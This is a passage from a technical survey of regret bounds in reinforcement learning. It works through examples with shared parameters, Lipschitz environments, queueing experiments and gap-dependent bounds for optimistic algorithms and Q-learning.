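In the running example, suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities of action a. It also knows that b leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4 + x, and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.3 − x. The only unknown is x, and its true value is 0. Action b is better than a in both states if x is above 0.1.

Each try of b still yields 0.0201 units of evidence against x = 0.1 in state 1 and 0.0282 in state 2. With independent entries, the learner had to run both tests, and the constant was 7.09 + 5.07 = 12.17 after rounding. Now both tests measure the same x, so the learner needs only the one in state 2, which adds less regret. The constant falls to 5.07, and the regret at a million steps falls from 168 to 70. If every state had ten identical copies, all sharing x, the constant would still be 5.07, compared with about 122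 for independent entries.

Thompson sampling does slightly worse than this, because it only plays policies that are optimal for some x, namely a in both states and b in both states. It never uses the best test, b in state 2 only, which isn't optimal for any x. Under b in both states, the process spends 3/7 of its time in state 1, which gives 0.0247 units of evidence and 1/7 regret per step. The constant is therefore 5.78, which is 14 percent above the minimum.

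The number of parameters alone does not determine the constant. If the two probabilities of action a were also unknown, there would be three parameters instead of one, but the learner would learn the new ones by playing optimally, so the lower bound would stay at 5.07. The upper bound would double because of the factor for the prior. If b instead had a separate unknown shift in each state, there would be only two parameters, but the learner would need both tests again and the constant would return to 12.17. If x also changed a's probabilities, say to 0.5 + x/2 and 0.2 − x/2, there would still be one parameter, but the learner would learn it by playing optimally and the constant would be 0.

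### The simulation

Gopalan and Mannor tested the algorithm on a queue that holds up to 50 packets, so it has 51 states. Slow service succeeds with probability 0.3 and is free. Fast service succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 25 per step. Each waiting packet costs 1 per step, and each served packet earns 200.

The arrival rate is a bell-shaped function of the queue length, with a maximum of 0.95. The two unknown parameters are the position of the peak and the width of the curve. In the true environment, these are 0.6 and 0.3 times the number of states. The probability of an arrival is therefore about 0.13 when the queue is empty and highest at a length of about 31. The best possible gain is 96.4088.

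The experiment compared TSMDP, which uses Thompson sampling, with UCRL2 at horizons T from 10 to 1,000,000 steps, with 1,000 runs each. UCRL2 was run with failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1/T. The plots show the mean regret and the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. TSMDP had significantly lower regret than UCRL2 as the horizon grew.

UCRL2's large confidence sets explain much of this. UCRL2 estimates 5,100 free transition probabilities, while Thompson sampling estimates two parameters. With 51 states and a failure probability of 0.1, the confidence set for a state-action pair after a million steps rules out no transition probabilities unless UCRL2 has tried the pair about 3,100 times. To detect a total difference of 0.2 in the transition probabilities, UCRL2 needs about 310,000 tries. A million steps spread evenly over the 102 pairs provide fewer than 10,000 tries for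 each.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of knowing the curve's shape than about the value of random draws. An optimistic algorithm that was also given the shape would have been a closer comparison.

The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that the prior gives the true curve some weight. The prior was uniform over a grid of 190 curves, with widths from 0.2 to 2.0 times the number of states in steps of 0.2, and the true width of 0.3 isn't on this grid. Thompson sampling presumably did well anyway because some curve on the grid leads to a similar policy. If that policy isn't exactly optimal, regret will eventually grow in proportion to T.

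### What the logarithmic bound leaves out

The theorem bounds the number of wrong actions, regardless of how much regret each one adds. In the running example with independent entries, the longest path has 149 log T steps under the policy that plays b only in state 1 and 57 log T steps under the policy that plays b only in state 2. The factor for the prior doubles the total from 206 log T to 412 log T. Each wrong action adds 1/7 to the regret, so the theorem guarantees a regret of about 59 log T, nearly five times the optimal 12.17 log T. The remaining slack comes from counting every step under a wrong policy as a wrong action, even though the policy that plays b only in state 1 plays it on just one step in three.

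The bound also doesn't imply logarithmic expected regret. In the proof, B contains terms proportional to 1/δ. A failed run can lose an amount proportional to T, so expected regret can be as large as the logarithmic term plus B + δT. The sum of 1/δ and δT is smallest at δ = 1/√T, where it is of order √T. Mete and colleagues' logarithmic bound covers expected regret, but only for independent entries.

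B can also be very large because it may depend on N, the number of candidate policies, even though sharing parameters removes N from C. For a finite list, Gopalan and Mannor show that the probability of drawing the true parameter never falls below its prior weight times e^(−λN), where λ depends on the list. Their proof uses this floor to bound the number of draws of exposed rivals. With the 22 threshold policies and λ = 1, the floor is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the prior weight.

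A companion theorem bounds realised regret. With probability at least 1 − 2δ and for large enough T, it is at most of order

√(T/τ) log( (log T) / δ )

where τ is the average time between visits to the start state under the optimal policy. The square root comes from the random fluctuation in realised regret, and the wrong actions add only a logarithmic term. The number of states and actions doesn't appear in the leading term, unlike in the bound for UCRL2, though it can affect how large T has to be.

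### Later results for queues

Later work on particular queues has confirmed that regret can stay bounded when optimal play reveals the unknown parameters. *Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (Cohen, Subramanian and Zhang, 2022) studies a dispatcher who admits or rejects each arriving customer without knowing the arrival rate or the service rate. A served customer earns R, and each customer in the system costs C per unit of time. The optimal policy admits customers while the queue is shorter than some threshold.

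If the optimal threshold is at least 1, optimal play keeps admitting customers, and the dispatcher can learn the service rate from their service times. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues has bounded regret in this case. If service is so slow that a customer costs more than R even when served immediately, the optimal threshold is 0. Optimal play then rejects everyone, so the dispatcher gets no information about the service rate.

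The bandit formula also gives the constant for this second case. Let R and C both be 1 and let the true service rate be 0.8. A customer who enters an empty system has an average cost of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the gap for admitting one is 0.25. Admission would be worthwhile if the service rate were above 1, and one complete service yields log 0.8 + 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.0269 units of evidence against a rate of 1. The constant is 0.25/0.0269 = 9.3, so after a million arrivals the regret from testing is about 129. The arrival rate doesn't matter, because the dispatcher sees arrivals without admitting anyone.

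The algorithm's regret comes close to this logarithmic growth. The algorithm works in batches. If the last estimated threshold was 0, it admits a few customers at the start of batch j with probability (log j)^ε / j. Without these trials, a few unusually long services at the beginning could lead the dispatcher to reject customers forever. The probabilities add up to slightly more than a logarithm, and the regret after N arrivals is of order (log N)^(1+ε) for any chosen ε > 0.

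The dispatcher doesn't know which case applies, so choosing how often to run such trials involves a trade-off. *Learning to Admit Optimally in an M/M/k/k+N Queueing System* (2022) reports that a schedule with frequent trials had lower regret when the service rate was above C/R and higher regret when it was below.

### Later results for general parameters

Results for broader classes mostly give a square-root rate, and many of them bound Bayesian regret, the average of expected regret over environments drawn from the prior. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Thompson sampling to queues of unlimited length, where the costs are unbounded too. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is of order

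d h^d √(A T)

where d is the number of queues and h the largest number of customers that can join in one step. They need every policy in use to keep the queues stable under every parameter in the prior, a condition that finite queues meet more easily. One of their examples has a fast and a slow server with a shared waiting line, where the learner has to find the queue length above which the slow server is worth using.

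In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) proved that plain Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of order √(S A H³ K) over K episodes of length H, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate for all priors. Earlier proofs of comparable rates needed priors that treat different entries as independent, but a prior over a single arrival rate makes all entries depend on each other.

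The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. Expected regret in an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled environment, where it is optimal, and its value in the true one. This equality holds only on average over the prior, so it gives no guarantee for any one arrival rate.

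The general bound doesn't become smaller when the prior has only a few parameters. But Goo and Hong also prove a bound of order d √(H³ K) for environments with known rewards whose transition probabilities are a mixture of known ones with d unknown weights. The queue with an unknown arrival rate is one of these environments, with d = 2, because each of its transition probabilities is a mixture of the probabilities with and without an arrival. With 21 states and 2 actions, the leading factor falls from √42 ≈ 6.5 to 2.

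*Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) contains a counterpart to the theorem on policies that expose the same rival. It defines the width as the number of policies a learner has to run in order to evaluate all the others. For example, a shop that sees its sales but not the demand can work out from its sales with a stock of 100 what it would have sold with any smaller stock. Running the policy with the most stock is therefore enough to evaluate the rest, so the width is 1.

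Their algorithm runs only the most informative of the remaining policies and discards any policies that turn out to be worse. Its regret is of order √(w d T), where w is the width and d the number of policy parameters, with further factors for the bias span and for information lost in the evaluation. They apply it to a queue where the manager can adjust the service rate to the queue length. The resulting bound doesn't grow with the number of available service rates, whereas an earlier bound for this problem did.

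## Transitions and rewards that vary smoothly

Describing a whole table of transitions and rewards with a few parameters requires a formula for every entry. Often the learner knows only that similar state-action pairs have similar transitions and rewards. For example, a queue of 14 customers behaves much like a queue of 15, even if nobody can write down the exact relationship. In a class of such environments, data on one state-action pair give information about nearby pairs and little or none about distant ones.

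Ok and colleagues make this precise by giving every state and every action a position, so that there are distances d(s, z) between states and d(a, c) between actions. An environment belongs to the Lipschitz class if, for any two pairs (s, a) and (z, c),

Σ over s′ of |p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | z, c)| ≤ L d(s, z) + L′ d(a, c)

and the mean rewards of the two pairs differ by at most the same amount. The learner knows the constants L and L′, which limit how fast the environment can change. (The paper also allows powers of the distances.)

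### When the limit matters

In the running example, put state 1 at position 0 and state 2 at position 1. The rewards are known, so only the limit on transitions matters. Action b leads to state 2 with probability 0.4 from state 1 and 0.7 from state 2. The absolute differences between these two next-state distributions add up to 0.6, so a value of L below 0.6 would exclude the true environment.

With independent entries, the learner had to rule out separately that b reaches state 2 from state 1 with probability above 0.5 and that b stays in state 2 with probability above 0.8. A small L links these two probabilities. If L = 0.7, b can stay in state 2 with probability 0.8 only if it also reaches state 2 from state 1 with probability at least 0.45. The learner tries b 49.7 log T times in state 1 anyway, and these tries provide a quarter of the evidence needed to rule out that b stays in state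 2 with probability above 0.8. It therefore needs only 26.5 log T tries in state 2 instead of 35.5 log T.

| Limit L on transitions | Tries of b in state 1 | Tries of b in state 2 | Regret constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 49.7 log T | 35.5 log T | 12.17 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 log T | 26.5 log T | 10.88 |
| 0.6 | 49.7 log T | 0 | 7.09 |

When L is 0.8 or more, smoothness does not lower the constant. Ok and colleagues use the same L for rewards as for transitions, and the jump in reward from 0 to 1 forces L to be at least 1, so the constant would stay at 12.17 under their exact definition.

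Smoothness matters more when there are many similar states. With ten copies of each state and independent entries, the constant was about 122. If L = 0.8 and the copies of a state lie at nearly the same point, they must have nearly the same transition probabilities, and the constant returns to 12.17. If neighbouring copies are 0.25 apart, their transition distributions may differ by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is exactly enough to make b optimal. One copy can then change on its own, and the constant is about 122 again.

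### A bound that need not grow with the number of states

To bound the constant for any environment in the class, Ok and colleagues start from the same step they used to derive their upper bound for independent entries. This step shows that a confusing environment M′ must change the distributions at some suboptimal pair x′ by at least Δ(x′)/(sp + 1).

Now consider a nearby pair x. Between x′ and x, the distributions of the true environment M can drift by at most the smoothness limit, and so can those of M′. The difference between M and M′ at x is therefore at least

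Δ(x′)/(sp + 1) − 2 (L × distance between the states + L′ × distance between the actions)

By Pinsker's inequality, each try of x yields at least half the square of this number, if it is positive, as evidence against M′.

The learner can therefore make do with a set of test pairs. Take the suboptimal pair with the largest gap as the first test pair, and cross out all pairs so close to it that the subtracted term is at most half of (minimum gap)/(sp + 1). Repeat with the remaining pairs until none are left. Each test pair gets 8 (sp + 1)²/(minimum gap)² × log T tries, which is enough to rule out every confusing environment that changes a pair near it. An action gap is at most sp + 1, so

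regret constant ≤ 8 (sp + 1)³ S_lip A_lip / (minimum gap)²

S_lip × A_lip is an upper bound on the number of test pairs. If the states lie in an n-dimensional box with side D, S_lip is the smaller of S and

( 8 L (sp + 1) D √n / (minimum gap) + 1 )^n

and A_lip is the analogous number for actions. The number of states can grow without limit while S_lip stays the same, as long as the bias span and the minimum gap don't change. Those two conditions can fail. For example, a larger waiting room can increase the bias span of a queue, and a finer grid of actions usually shrinks the minimum gap.

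The bound is much more sensitive to small gaps than the upper bound for independent entries, which is proportional to 1/(minimum gap), because it depends on 1/(minimum gap)² and smaller gaps also require more test pairs. With one-dimensional states and actions on fine grids, halving the gap can multiply the bound by 16.

### DEL

Ok and colleagues also give an algorithm, Directed Exploration Learning (DEL), that aims at the exact constant for any class. It combines the exploration targets of the bandit algorithm OSSB with the well-tried actions of Burnetas and Katehakis. In a state that the learner has visited n times, DEL estimates the environment from all data so far and takes the first of these steps that applies:

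1. If every action that looks optimal is about to fall below (log n)² tries, play the least-tried of them.
2. If some action has fewer than log n / (1 + log log n) tries, play the least-tried action.
3. Divide the number of tries of every state-action pair by (1 + γ)(1 + log t), where γ > 0 is a safety margin. If the results satisfy all constraints of the lower bound for the estimated environment, play the action that looks best.
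4. Otherwise, solve the minimisation in the lower bound for the estimated environment, and play the least-tried action that is behind its target.

After 1,000 visits, the thresholds are 48 tries in the first step and 2.4 in the second, so forced exploration takes up few steps.

The theorem bounds the limit of regret divided by log T by 1 + γ times the best constant. It requires an ergodic environment with rewards of 0 or 1, and a minimisation whose solution is unique and changes continuously with the environment. The true environment must also lie in the interior of the class, so any small enough change to its nonzero transition probabilities and its rewards leaves it in the class. This last condition excludes finite lists of environments and most classes with a few shared parameters. In the running example, it excludes L = 0.6, where the slightest change to b in one state can violate the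 smoothness limit, but allows L = 0.7. Matni and colleagues restate the theorem without these conditions or the factor 1 + γ, but the original result needs the conditions and the factor.

The exact minimisation has infinitely many constraints, one for each confusing environment. For the Lipschitz class, Ok and colleagues use the evidence from neighbours derived above to replace them with one inequality per suboptimal pair, which gives an ordinary linear program. Its constant is larger than the exact one but still satisfies the bound in terms of S_lip and A_lip.

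### The two-cluster experiment

Ok and colleagues tested this simplified version on an environment with two clusters of states, one with states placed at random between −0.1 and 0 and the other between 1 and 1.1. Each state has two actions, "stay" and "move". Choosing "move" leads to a random state of the other cluster with probability 0.9 and to a random state of the same cluster otherwise, while "stay" does the reverse. The only reward is 1 for choosing "move" in the first cluster, so always moving is optimal.

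The experiment compared two versions of DEL with γ = 1, one using the constraints for independent entries and one using those for the Lipschitz class. It ran for 50,000 steps and averaged over 48 random samples. The Lipschitz version had much lower regret, and as the number of states grew, its advantage increased while its final regret barely rose.

The gain is 1/2, the bias span is 5/9, and the action *stay* has a gap of 5/9 in the first cluster and 4/9 in the second. The smallest L that fits the environment is 1.6. Under the constraints for independent entries, DEL has to try *stay* 15.7 log T times in each state of the first cluster and 24.5 log T times in each state of the second, so the regret constant is 9.8 S. Under the Lipschitz constraints, it is enough to try *stay* in one state near the middle of each cluster, 51 log T times in the first and 127 log T times in the second. The regret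 constant is then about 85 for any number of states.

With 100 states, the constant is 980 for independent entries and 85 for the Lipschitz class. After 50,000 steps, the version for independent entries would aim to have tried the action "stay" about 47,000 times, so it would spend nearly the whole run exploring. The Lipschitz version would need about 4,200 tries.

The general formula gives a much weaker bound here. S_lip is 55, and the upper bound on the constant is about 16,700. The version of Ok and colleagues gives an upper bound of 21.8 S for independent entries, so the Lipschitz formula gives a lower value only above roughly 770 states.

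### Matching the constant for any class

DEL covers ergodic environments. Dong and Ma, in *Asymptotic Instance-Optimal Algorithms for Interactive Decision Making*, treat a more general problem in which the learner chooses one decision per round and then sees an observation. In an episodic MDP, the decision is a policy and the observation is everything that happens in the episode. The class of environments can be almost anything. The regret constant has the same meaning as before, and their algorithm attains it in the limit. It estimates the environment from some initial trials, computes which experiments could confirm the estimate with the least regret, and runs them.

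Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, point out that this limit is reached only at very large T. Besides the constant times log T, the regret bound of Dong and Ma has a term that grows more slowly with T but is proportional to a power of the number of policies. A tabular episodic problem with S states, A actions and H steps has A^(HS) deterministic policies. With 2 actions, that is 64 policies for 2 states and 3 steps, and 2^50, or about 10^15, for 10 states and 5 steps. The main term dominates only once log T, rather than T, exceeds a power of this number. Wagenmaker and Foster add that neither Dong and Ma's algorithm nor DEL attains optimal performance in the tabular setting until T is doubly exponential in the number of states.

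Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the lower bound includes only the regret from running the best experiments, not the regret from finding out which experiments are best. Wagenmaker and Foster illustrate this with a bandit that has A ordinary arms and N arms that always give a reward of 0 but display the number of an ordinary arm. One of these N arms displays the best arm at least nine times out of ten, and the others display a random number. Once the learner knows which arm is informative, a few pulls of it reveal the best ordinary arm, so the regret constant does not grow with N or A. But to find the informative arm when N = 1,000, the learner has to try about 500 arms on average. If the best ordinary arm gives a reward of about 0.5, this adds at least 250 to the regret. The square-root bounds don't reflect this regret either, since an algorithm can ignore the N arms and still have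 regret of order √(AT).

They use the allocation-estimation coefficient to measure how much exploration it takes to find a good mix of tests. It starts from a guess at the true environment and two probability distributions over decisions: λ, a proposal for the best mix of tests, and ω, which is used for exploring. The coefficient is the number of rounds of ω needed to collect one unit of evidence against every environment that would require a mix noticeably different from λ. The distributions λ and ω are chosen to make this number as small as possible, and the guess is the one for which that minimum is largest.

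The algorithm AE² uses this definition. When it lacks enough evidence to exploit, it draws its decision from a mixture of λ and ω for the current estimate. If λ is close to the best mix for the true environment, exploration adds little more regret than the minimum. If not, ω produces evidence that the estimate is wrong, so this can't continue for long.

Wagenmaker and Foster prove that the regret of AE² is at most (1 + ε) times the best constant times log T, plus terms that grow more slowly and depend on the coefficient. For tabular MDPs, a refined version of AE² makes these slower-growing terms polynomial in S, A, H and the inverse of the minimum policy gap, whereas earlier bounds had exponential terms. This result assumes that the optimal policy is unique and that every transition has at least some minimum probability, although the bound depends only on the logarithm of that probability.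 The second assumption is strong, since many transitions are impossible in most queues and board games.

Even with polynomial terms, the asymptotic regime can start late. Wagenmaker and Foster also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that stays within a factor of 2 of the best constant in every environment of the class and finds a nearly optimal mix of tests with reasonable probability. For tables, such an algorithm needs log T to be at least of order SA/(ε × gap)². Even without the factor for ε, 2 states, 2 actions and a policy gap of 0.1 give 400, which log T reaches only at about 10^174 episodes. This calculation ignores constants, but the required log T is large for a general reason. An algorithm with nearly optimal regret can spend only about log T episodes on suboptimal policies, and everything it learns about the best tests has to come from those episodes or from optimal play.

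The lower bound applies only to algorithms that learn the best mix of tests, so it doesn't rule out low regret at realistic horizons. But it casts doubt on computing the mix exactly and following it, as DEL does, when T is a million.

### Continuous states and actions

The Lipschitz bound requires a minimum gap, and with continuous actions there usually isn't one. In a single-state example with actions between 0 and 1, Gaussian rewards of variance 1, and a mean reward that falls by 1 per unit of distance from the best action, the action at distance u has a gap of u. A confusing environment could raise this action's mean reward just above the peak, but smoothness would force it to raise neighbouring actions too, over a range proportional to u. Ruling out this environment takes about 2 log T / u² pulls in that range, each with a regret of about u, for a total of about 2 log T / u.

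For u = 0.1 this is 20 log T, and for u = 0.01 it is 200 log T. Because u can be arbitrarily small, the regret constant is infinite and regret must grow faster than log T. A learner can reasonably stop refining at a distance of about √(log T / T), where the remaining loss is no larger than the regret from further testing. Regret is then of order √(T log T), as for a two-armed bandit with the worst possible gap.

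Functions without a clear peak are harder. Suppose the mean reward is flat except for one bump of height h and width about h, somewhere in n dimensions. There are about h^(−n) places to look, and each takes about 1/h² pulls with a gap of h, so the search has a regret of about h^(−n−1). Ignoring the bump gives a regret of hT. The two are equal at h = T^(−1/(n+2)), where the regret is T^((n+1)/(n+2)). For a million steps, this is 10,000 in one dimension and 100,000 in four, ignoring constants. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, give this as the best possible rate for episodic Lipschitz MDPs, with K episodes in place of T and n as the combined dimension of states and actions.

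They also prove that regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their example hides a bandit problem in an MDP. The first action becomes the second state. The second action then determines the third state through an unknown function, scaled down so far that its variations are tiny. Each later step multiplies the state by L_p, the limit on how fast transitions can change, and the final state is the reward. Small differences early in the episode therefore become large ones at the end, and the learner faces a bandit whose reward varies L_p^(H−2) times as fast. The regret is at least of order

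L_p^(n(H−2)/(n+2)) × K^((n+1)/(n+2))

With L_p = 2, n = 2 and H = 12, the first factor is 32.

This exponential growth depends on how one measures smoothness. Maran and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so two deterministic moves to neighbouring points are close. Ok and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences, under which the same two moves are as far apart as possible, so the example lies outside their class. Their condition also prevents the compounding, because a small change in the current state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly, and so changes the expected future reward by at most a small fraction of its range.

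Regret bounds grow more slowly when rewards and transitions are smoother. Maran and colleagues study environments where both have ν derivatives with limited variation, and approximate them with polynomials, which makes the problem nearly linear. In two dimensions, their regret bound grows like K^0.83 for ν = 1 and K^0.58 for ν = 10, and the exponent approaches 1/2 as ν increases. The algorithm with this guarantee is too slow to run in practice. A faster one requires more smoothness and has a larger exponent.

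Adaptive discretisation instead uses the structure of the particular environment, starting with a coarse grid and refining only the regions that still look promising. In episodic problems, the zooming dimension replaces n in the exponent. This dimension measures how quickly the number of small cells needed to cover the nearly optimal region grows as the tolerance shrinks. It is zero for the single peak above and can be as large as n when the reward is flat.

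Kar and Singh (2024), in *Policy Zooming*, show that the advantage of zooming disappears in the continuing setting, where the usual zooming dimension approaches n as T grows. Their algorithm refines the space of policies instead. It keeps a list of active policies with confidence intervals for their average rewards, plays the most optimistic one, and adds a policy only when no active policy is close enough to predict its average reward. The regret is of order T^(1 − 1/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where z is the zooming dimension of the chosen policy class. For policies described by a single number, such as a threshold, z is at most 1 under a mild condition, so the exponent is at most 2/3. With ten state and action dimensions in total, the exponent for a fixed grid is 11/12. At a million steps, T^(2/3) is about 10,000 and T^(11/12) is about 316,000. If the average reward falls off sharply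 enough away from the best policy, z is 0 and regret is of order √T.

The analysis assumes that the process settles quickly into its long-run behaviour under every policy. It measures regret against the best policy in the chosen class, so if no threshold policy is optimal, regret against the true optimum still grows in proportion to T.

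## Learning in episodes with an unstructured table

Without smoothness or shared parameters, the assumed class of environments is again the one with independent entries. For ergodic environments in this class, the optimal constant of Burnetas and Katehakis leaves out additive terms that can be larger than any realistic horizon.

Such terms can arise in simple environments. Suppose a corridor has 21 states, and one action moves the learner a step to the right while the other returns it to the left end. One time in ten, the environment carries out the action the learner didn't choose. The corridor is ergodic, but a learner that always chooses to return reaches the right end only after 20 slips in a row, which takes about 10^20 steps on average. Classical proofs of logarithmic regret depend on such waiting times. Whether an action is best depends on the values of the states it leads to, so the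 proofs must allow time for the learner to visit every state often enough to know those values, whatever policy it has been following.

Simchowitz and Jamieson avoided these waiting times in the episodic setting, with S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. The terms of their bound for StrongEuler grow only polynomially with S, A and H.

### Optimistic values and surpluses

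An optimistic algorithm for episodes keeps an estimate Q⁺(s, a) that, with high probability, is never below the true Q(s, a). In each state it plays the action with the highest estimate. It computes the estimates backwards from the last step of the episode:

Q⁺(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V⁺(s′) + bonus

Here r̂ and p̂ are the observed mean reward and transition frequencies, and V⁺(s′) is the highest estimate in state s′ at the next step. The bonus makes up for estimation error and shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n tries.

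Part of the overestimate at a pair comes from later states, through V⁺. The rest arises at the pair itself, and Simchowitz and Jamieson call it the surplus:

U(s, a) = Q⁺(s, a) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V⁺(s′)

The expected surpluses along the path of the learner's policy sum to the difference between V⁺ in the starting state and the policy's true value there. Since V⁺ is at least the optimal value, this sum is at least the policy gap.

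After n tries, the surplus is at most about √(σ²L/n), where σ² is the variance of the reward plus the next state's value, and L is a logarithmic factor. Over n tries this sums to order √n, which leads to the usual square-root bound. The sum can't give a logarithmic bound, because the learner plays optimal actions in nearly all K episodes, and the surpluses of those actions add up to order √K even if the learner has stopped making mistakes.

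### The clipping argument

Simchowitz and Jamieson solve this by setting small surpluses to zero. They define clip[x | ε] as x if x is at least ε, and as 0 otherwise, and prove that for any optimistic algorithm

policy gap ≤ 2e Σ over h, s, a of ρ_h(s, a) clip[ U_h(s, a) | ε_h(s, a) ]

where e is 2.718 and ε_h(s, a) is the larger of (minimum gap)/(2H) and Δ_h(s, a)/(4H).

For optimal actions, the threshold depends on the minimum gap. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version of this step. A policy loses nothing in an episode before its first mistake, so the surpluses from that mistake onwards are enough to bound the policy gap. The policy gap is the expected sum of the action gaps, so a policy that makes a mistake with probability q has a policy gap of at least q × (minimum gap).

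Subtracting (minimum gap)/(2H) from every surplus after the first mistake removes at most q × (minimum gap)/2 from the sum, because there are at most H such surpluses. This is no more than half the policy gap, so the remaining sum is at least half the policy gap, and doubling it gives a valid bound again. Surpluses smaller than the amount subtracted become negative, and replacing them with zero only increases the sum.

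Clipping can use a higher threshold for suboptimal actions. The learner plays a suboptimal action only if its estimate of that action's value is at least the optimal value V(s), so the surplus at the state-action pair plus the expected overestimate at the next state must be at least Δ. If the surplus is above a threshold of order Δ/H, clipping keeps it. Otherwise, overestimates later in the episode account for almost all of Δ, so we can drop the small surplus and multiply the later surpluses by a factor of 1 + O(1/H) to compensate. Over H steps these factors multiply to at most a constant, so the bound doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

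The last step is to add up the remaining surpluses. For a pair with gap Δ, the surplus after n tries, √(σ²L/n), falls below Δ/(4H) once n exceeds 16H²σ²L/Δ². The surpluses up to that point sum to about 8Hσ²L/Δ. Since σ² is at most of order H², the pair contributes at most order H³L/Δ.

This proof sums surpluses, weighted by how often the policy reaches them, so a state that the learner hardly ever visits adds very little. It does not track when the learner stops playing a suboptimal action, which may happen long after the surplus at that action has become small, so the waiting times do not appear in the bound.

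### The three terms

With probability at least 1 − δ and for all K at once, the regret of StrongEuler is at most a constant times log(MT/δ) times the sum of three terms, where T = KH and M = (SAH)². The table gives the size of each term for an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. In this environment, every state has one optimal action throughout the episode, and all gaps are 0.5 except one, which is 0.1.

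| Term | Formula | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse gaps | Σ over suboptimal pairs of H³/Δ(s, a) | 168,000 |
| Optimal pairs | H³ × (number of optimal pairs)/(minimum gap) | 200,000 |
| Start-up cost | H⁴ S A max(S, H) log(MH/minimum gap) | 370 million |

Δ(s, a) is the smallest gap of the pair (s, a) over all steps. Setting δ = 1/T turns the result into a bound on expected regret.

For any set of gaps below H/8, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct an environment in which every consistent algorithm has regret of at least order H² log T × Σ 1/Δ(s, a). The inverse-gap term is therefore the best possible in general, up to a factor of H.

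The general theorem allows any cutoff ε, which gives a square-root rate when gaps are tiny. Ignoring logarithms, the m suboptimal pairs with gaps below ε together contribute √(mHT), and each of the others contributes H³/Δ. For example, suppose H = 10, T is a billion steps, and the smallest gap is 10^−6 instead of 0.1. For the pair with that gap, H³/Δ is a billion, which is no better than the trivial bound, but √(HT) is 100,000.

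The optimal pairs contribute the smaller of √(ZHT) and ZH³/(minimum gap), where Z is the number of such pairs. With the original gap of 0.1, the two expressions are equal at about 200 million steps. The cutoff appears only in the analysis, so the learner doesn't need to know the gaps. Since there are at most SA pairs, the regret is at most of order √(HSAT) plus the start-up term, up to logarithms.

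These bounds control one quantile of the regret, set by δ. For a similar optimistic algorithm, *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the probability that the regret exceeds any given level. This probability falls at a rate that depends on the minimum gap.

### The start-up cost

The start-up term is the largest part of the bound in this example. With δ = 1/T, log(MT/δ) is about 60, so the bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until T reaches about 20 billion steps. The unstated constants would push that threshold higher. The finite-time bound is therefore also uninformative at realistic horizons here, but it grows much more slowly with the size of the environment. Doubling the number of states makes the start-up term about four times as large, while each extra state in the corridor makes the waiting time ten times as long.

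The start-up loss arises because the algorithm estimates a distribution over S next states for each state-action pair, and the standard concentration inequalities need enough data before they become useful. Some start-up loss is unavoidable. In the continuing setting, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that for any algorithm there is an MDP of diameter at most D in which the algorithm loses at least a quarter of a unit of reward per step until T reaches DSA/32.

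Even for worst-case bounds, it is not known how much of the regret is avoidable. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives a bound whose leading term, √(SAK), has the best possible rate, but whose start-up term is of order S⁸A³. With 20 states and 5 actions, and ignoring logarithms, the leading term exceeds the start-up term only after about 10^23 episodes.

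Q-learning avoids the S² in the start-up cost by not estimating transition probabilities at all. It stores one number for each pair and step, so its memory grows in proportion to S instead of S². After the n-th try of a pair, it moves the stored estimate towards what it has just seen:

new Q⁺ = (1 − α) × old Q⁺ + α × (reward + V⁺ of the state reached + bonus)

with α = (H + 1)/(H + n) and a bonus of order √(H³L/n). Yang, Yang and Du (2020), in *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, proved that the expected regret of this algorithm is at most of order

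H⁶ S A log(SAT) / (minimum gap)

The algorithm is an existing one that already had a square-root guarantee, and it doesn't need to know the gap.

The surplus in Q-learning depends on estimation errors from earlier episodes, so the clipping proof doesn't carry over directly, and Yang and colleagues count mistakes instead. Whenever the learner plays an action with gap Δ, it has overestimated that action's value by at least Δ. At a given step of the episode, the overestimates in any m episodes add up to at most about C√m, where C doesn't depend on the gaps. If all m overestimates are at least x, then mx ≤ C√m, so m is at most C²/x².

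We can sort the overestimates by size into layers, the first running from the minimum gap to twice that gap, the next from twice to four times, and so on. The layer between x and 2x contributes at most 2x × C²/x² = 2C²/x. This bound halves with each layer, so the total is at most 4C²/(minimum gap).

The Q-learning bound has no S² term, unlike the StrongEuler bound, but it has a higher power of H, partly because Yang and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to change from step to step. With 5 actions, 10 steps and a minimum gap of 0.1, and with the unstated constants left out, the Q-learning bound is smaller than the StrongEuler bound only above about 50 states.

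The bound also treats every pair as if it had the minimum gap. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) improves the bound for the same algorithm by analysing optimal and suboptimal pairs separately, since the learner tries suboptimal pairs only about log T times. The new bound has a term H⁵/Δ for each suboptimal pair and a term of at most H⁵/(minimum gap) for each optimal pair, all multiplied by log(SAT), plus a separate term SAH³.

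### Why optimism pays for the minimum gap

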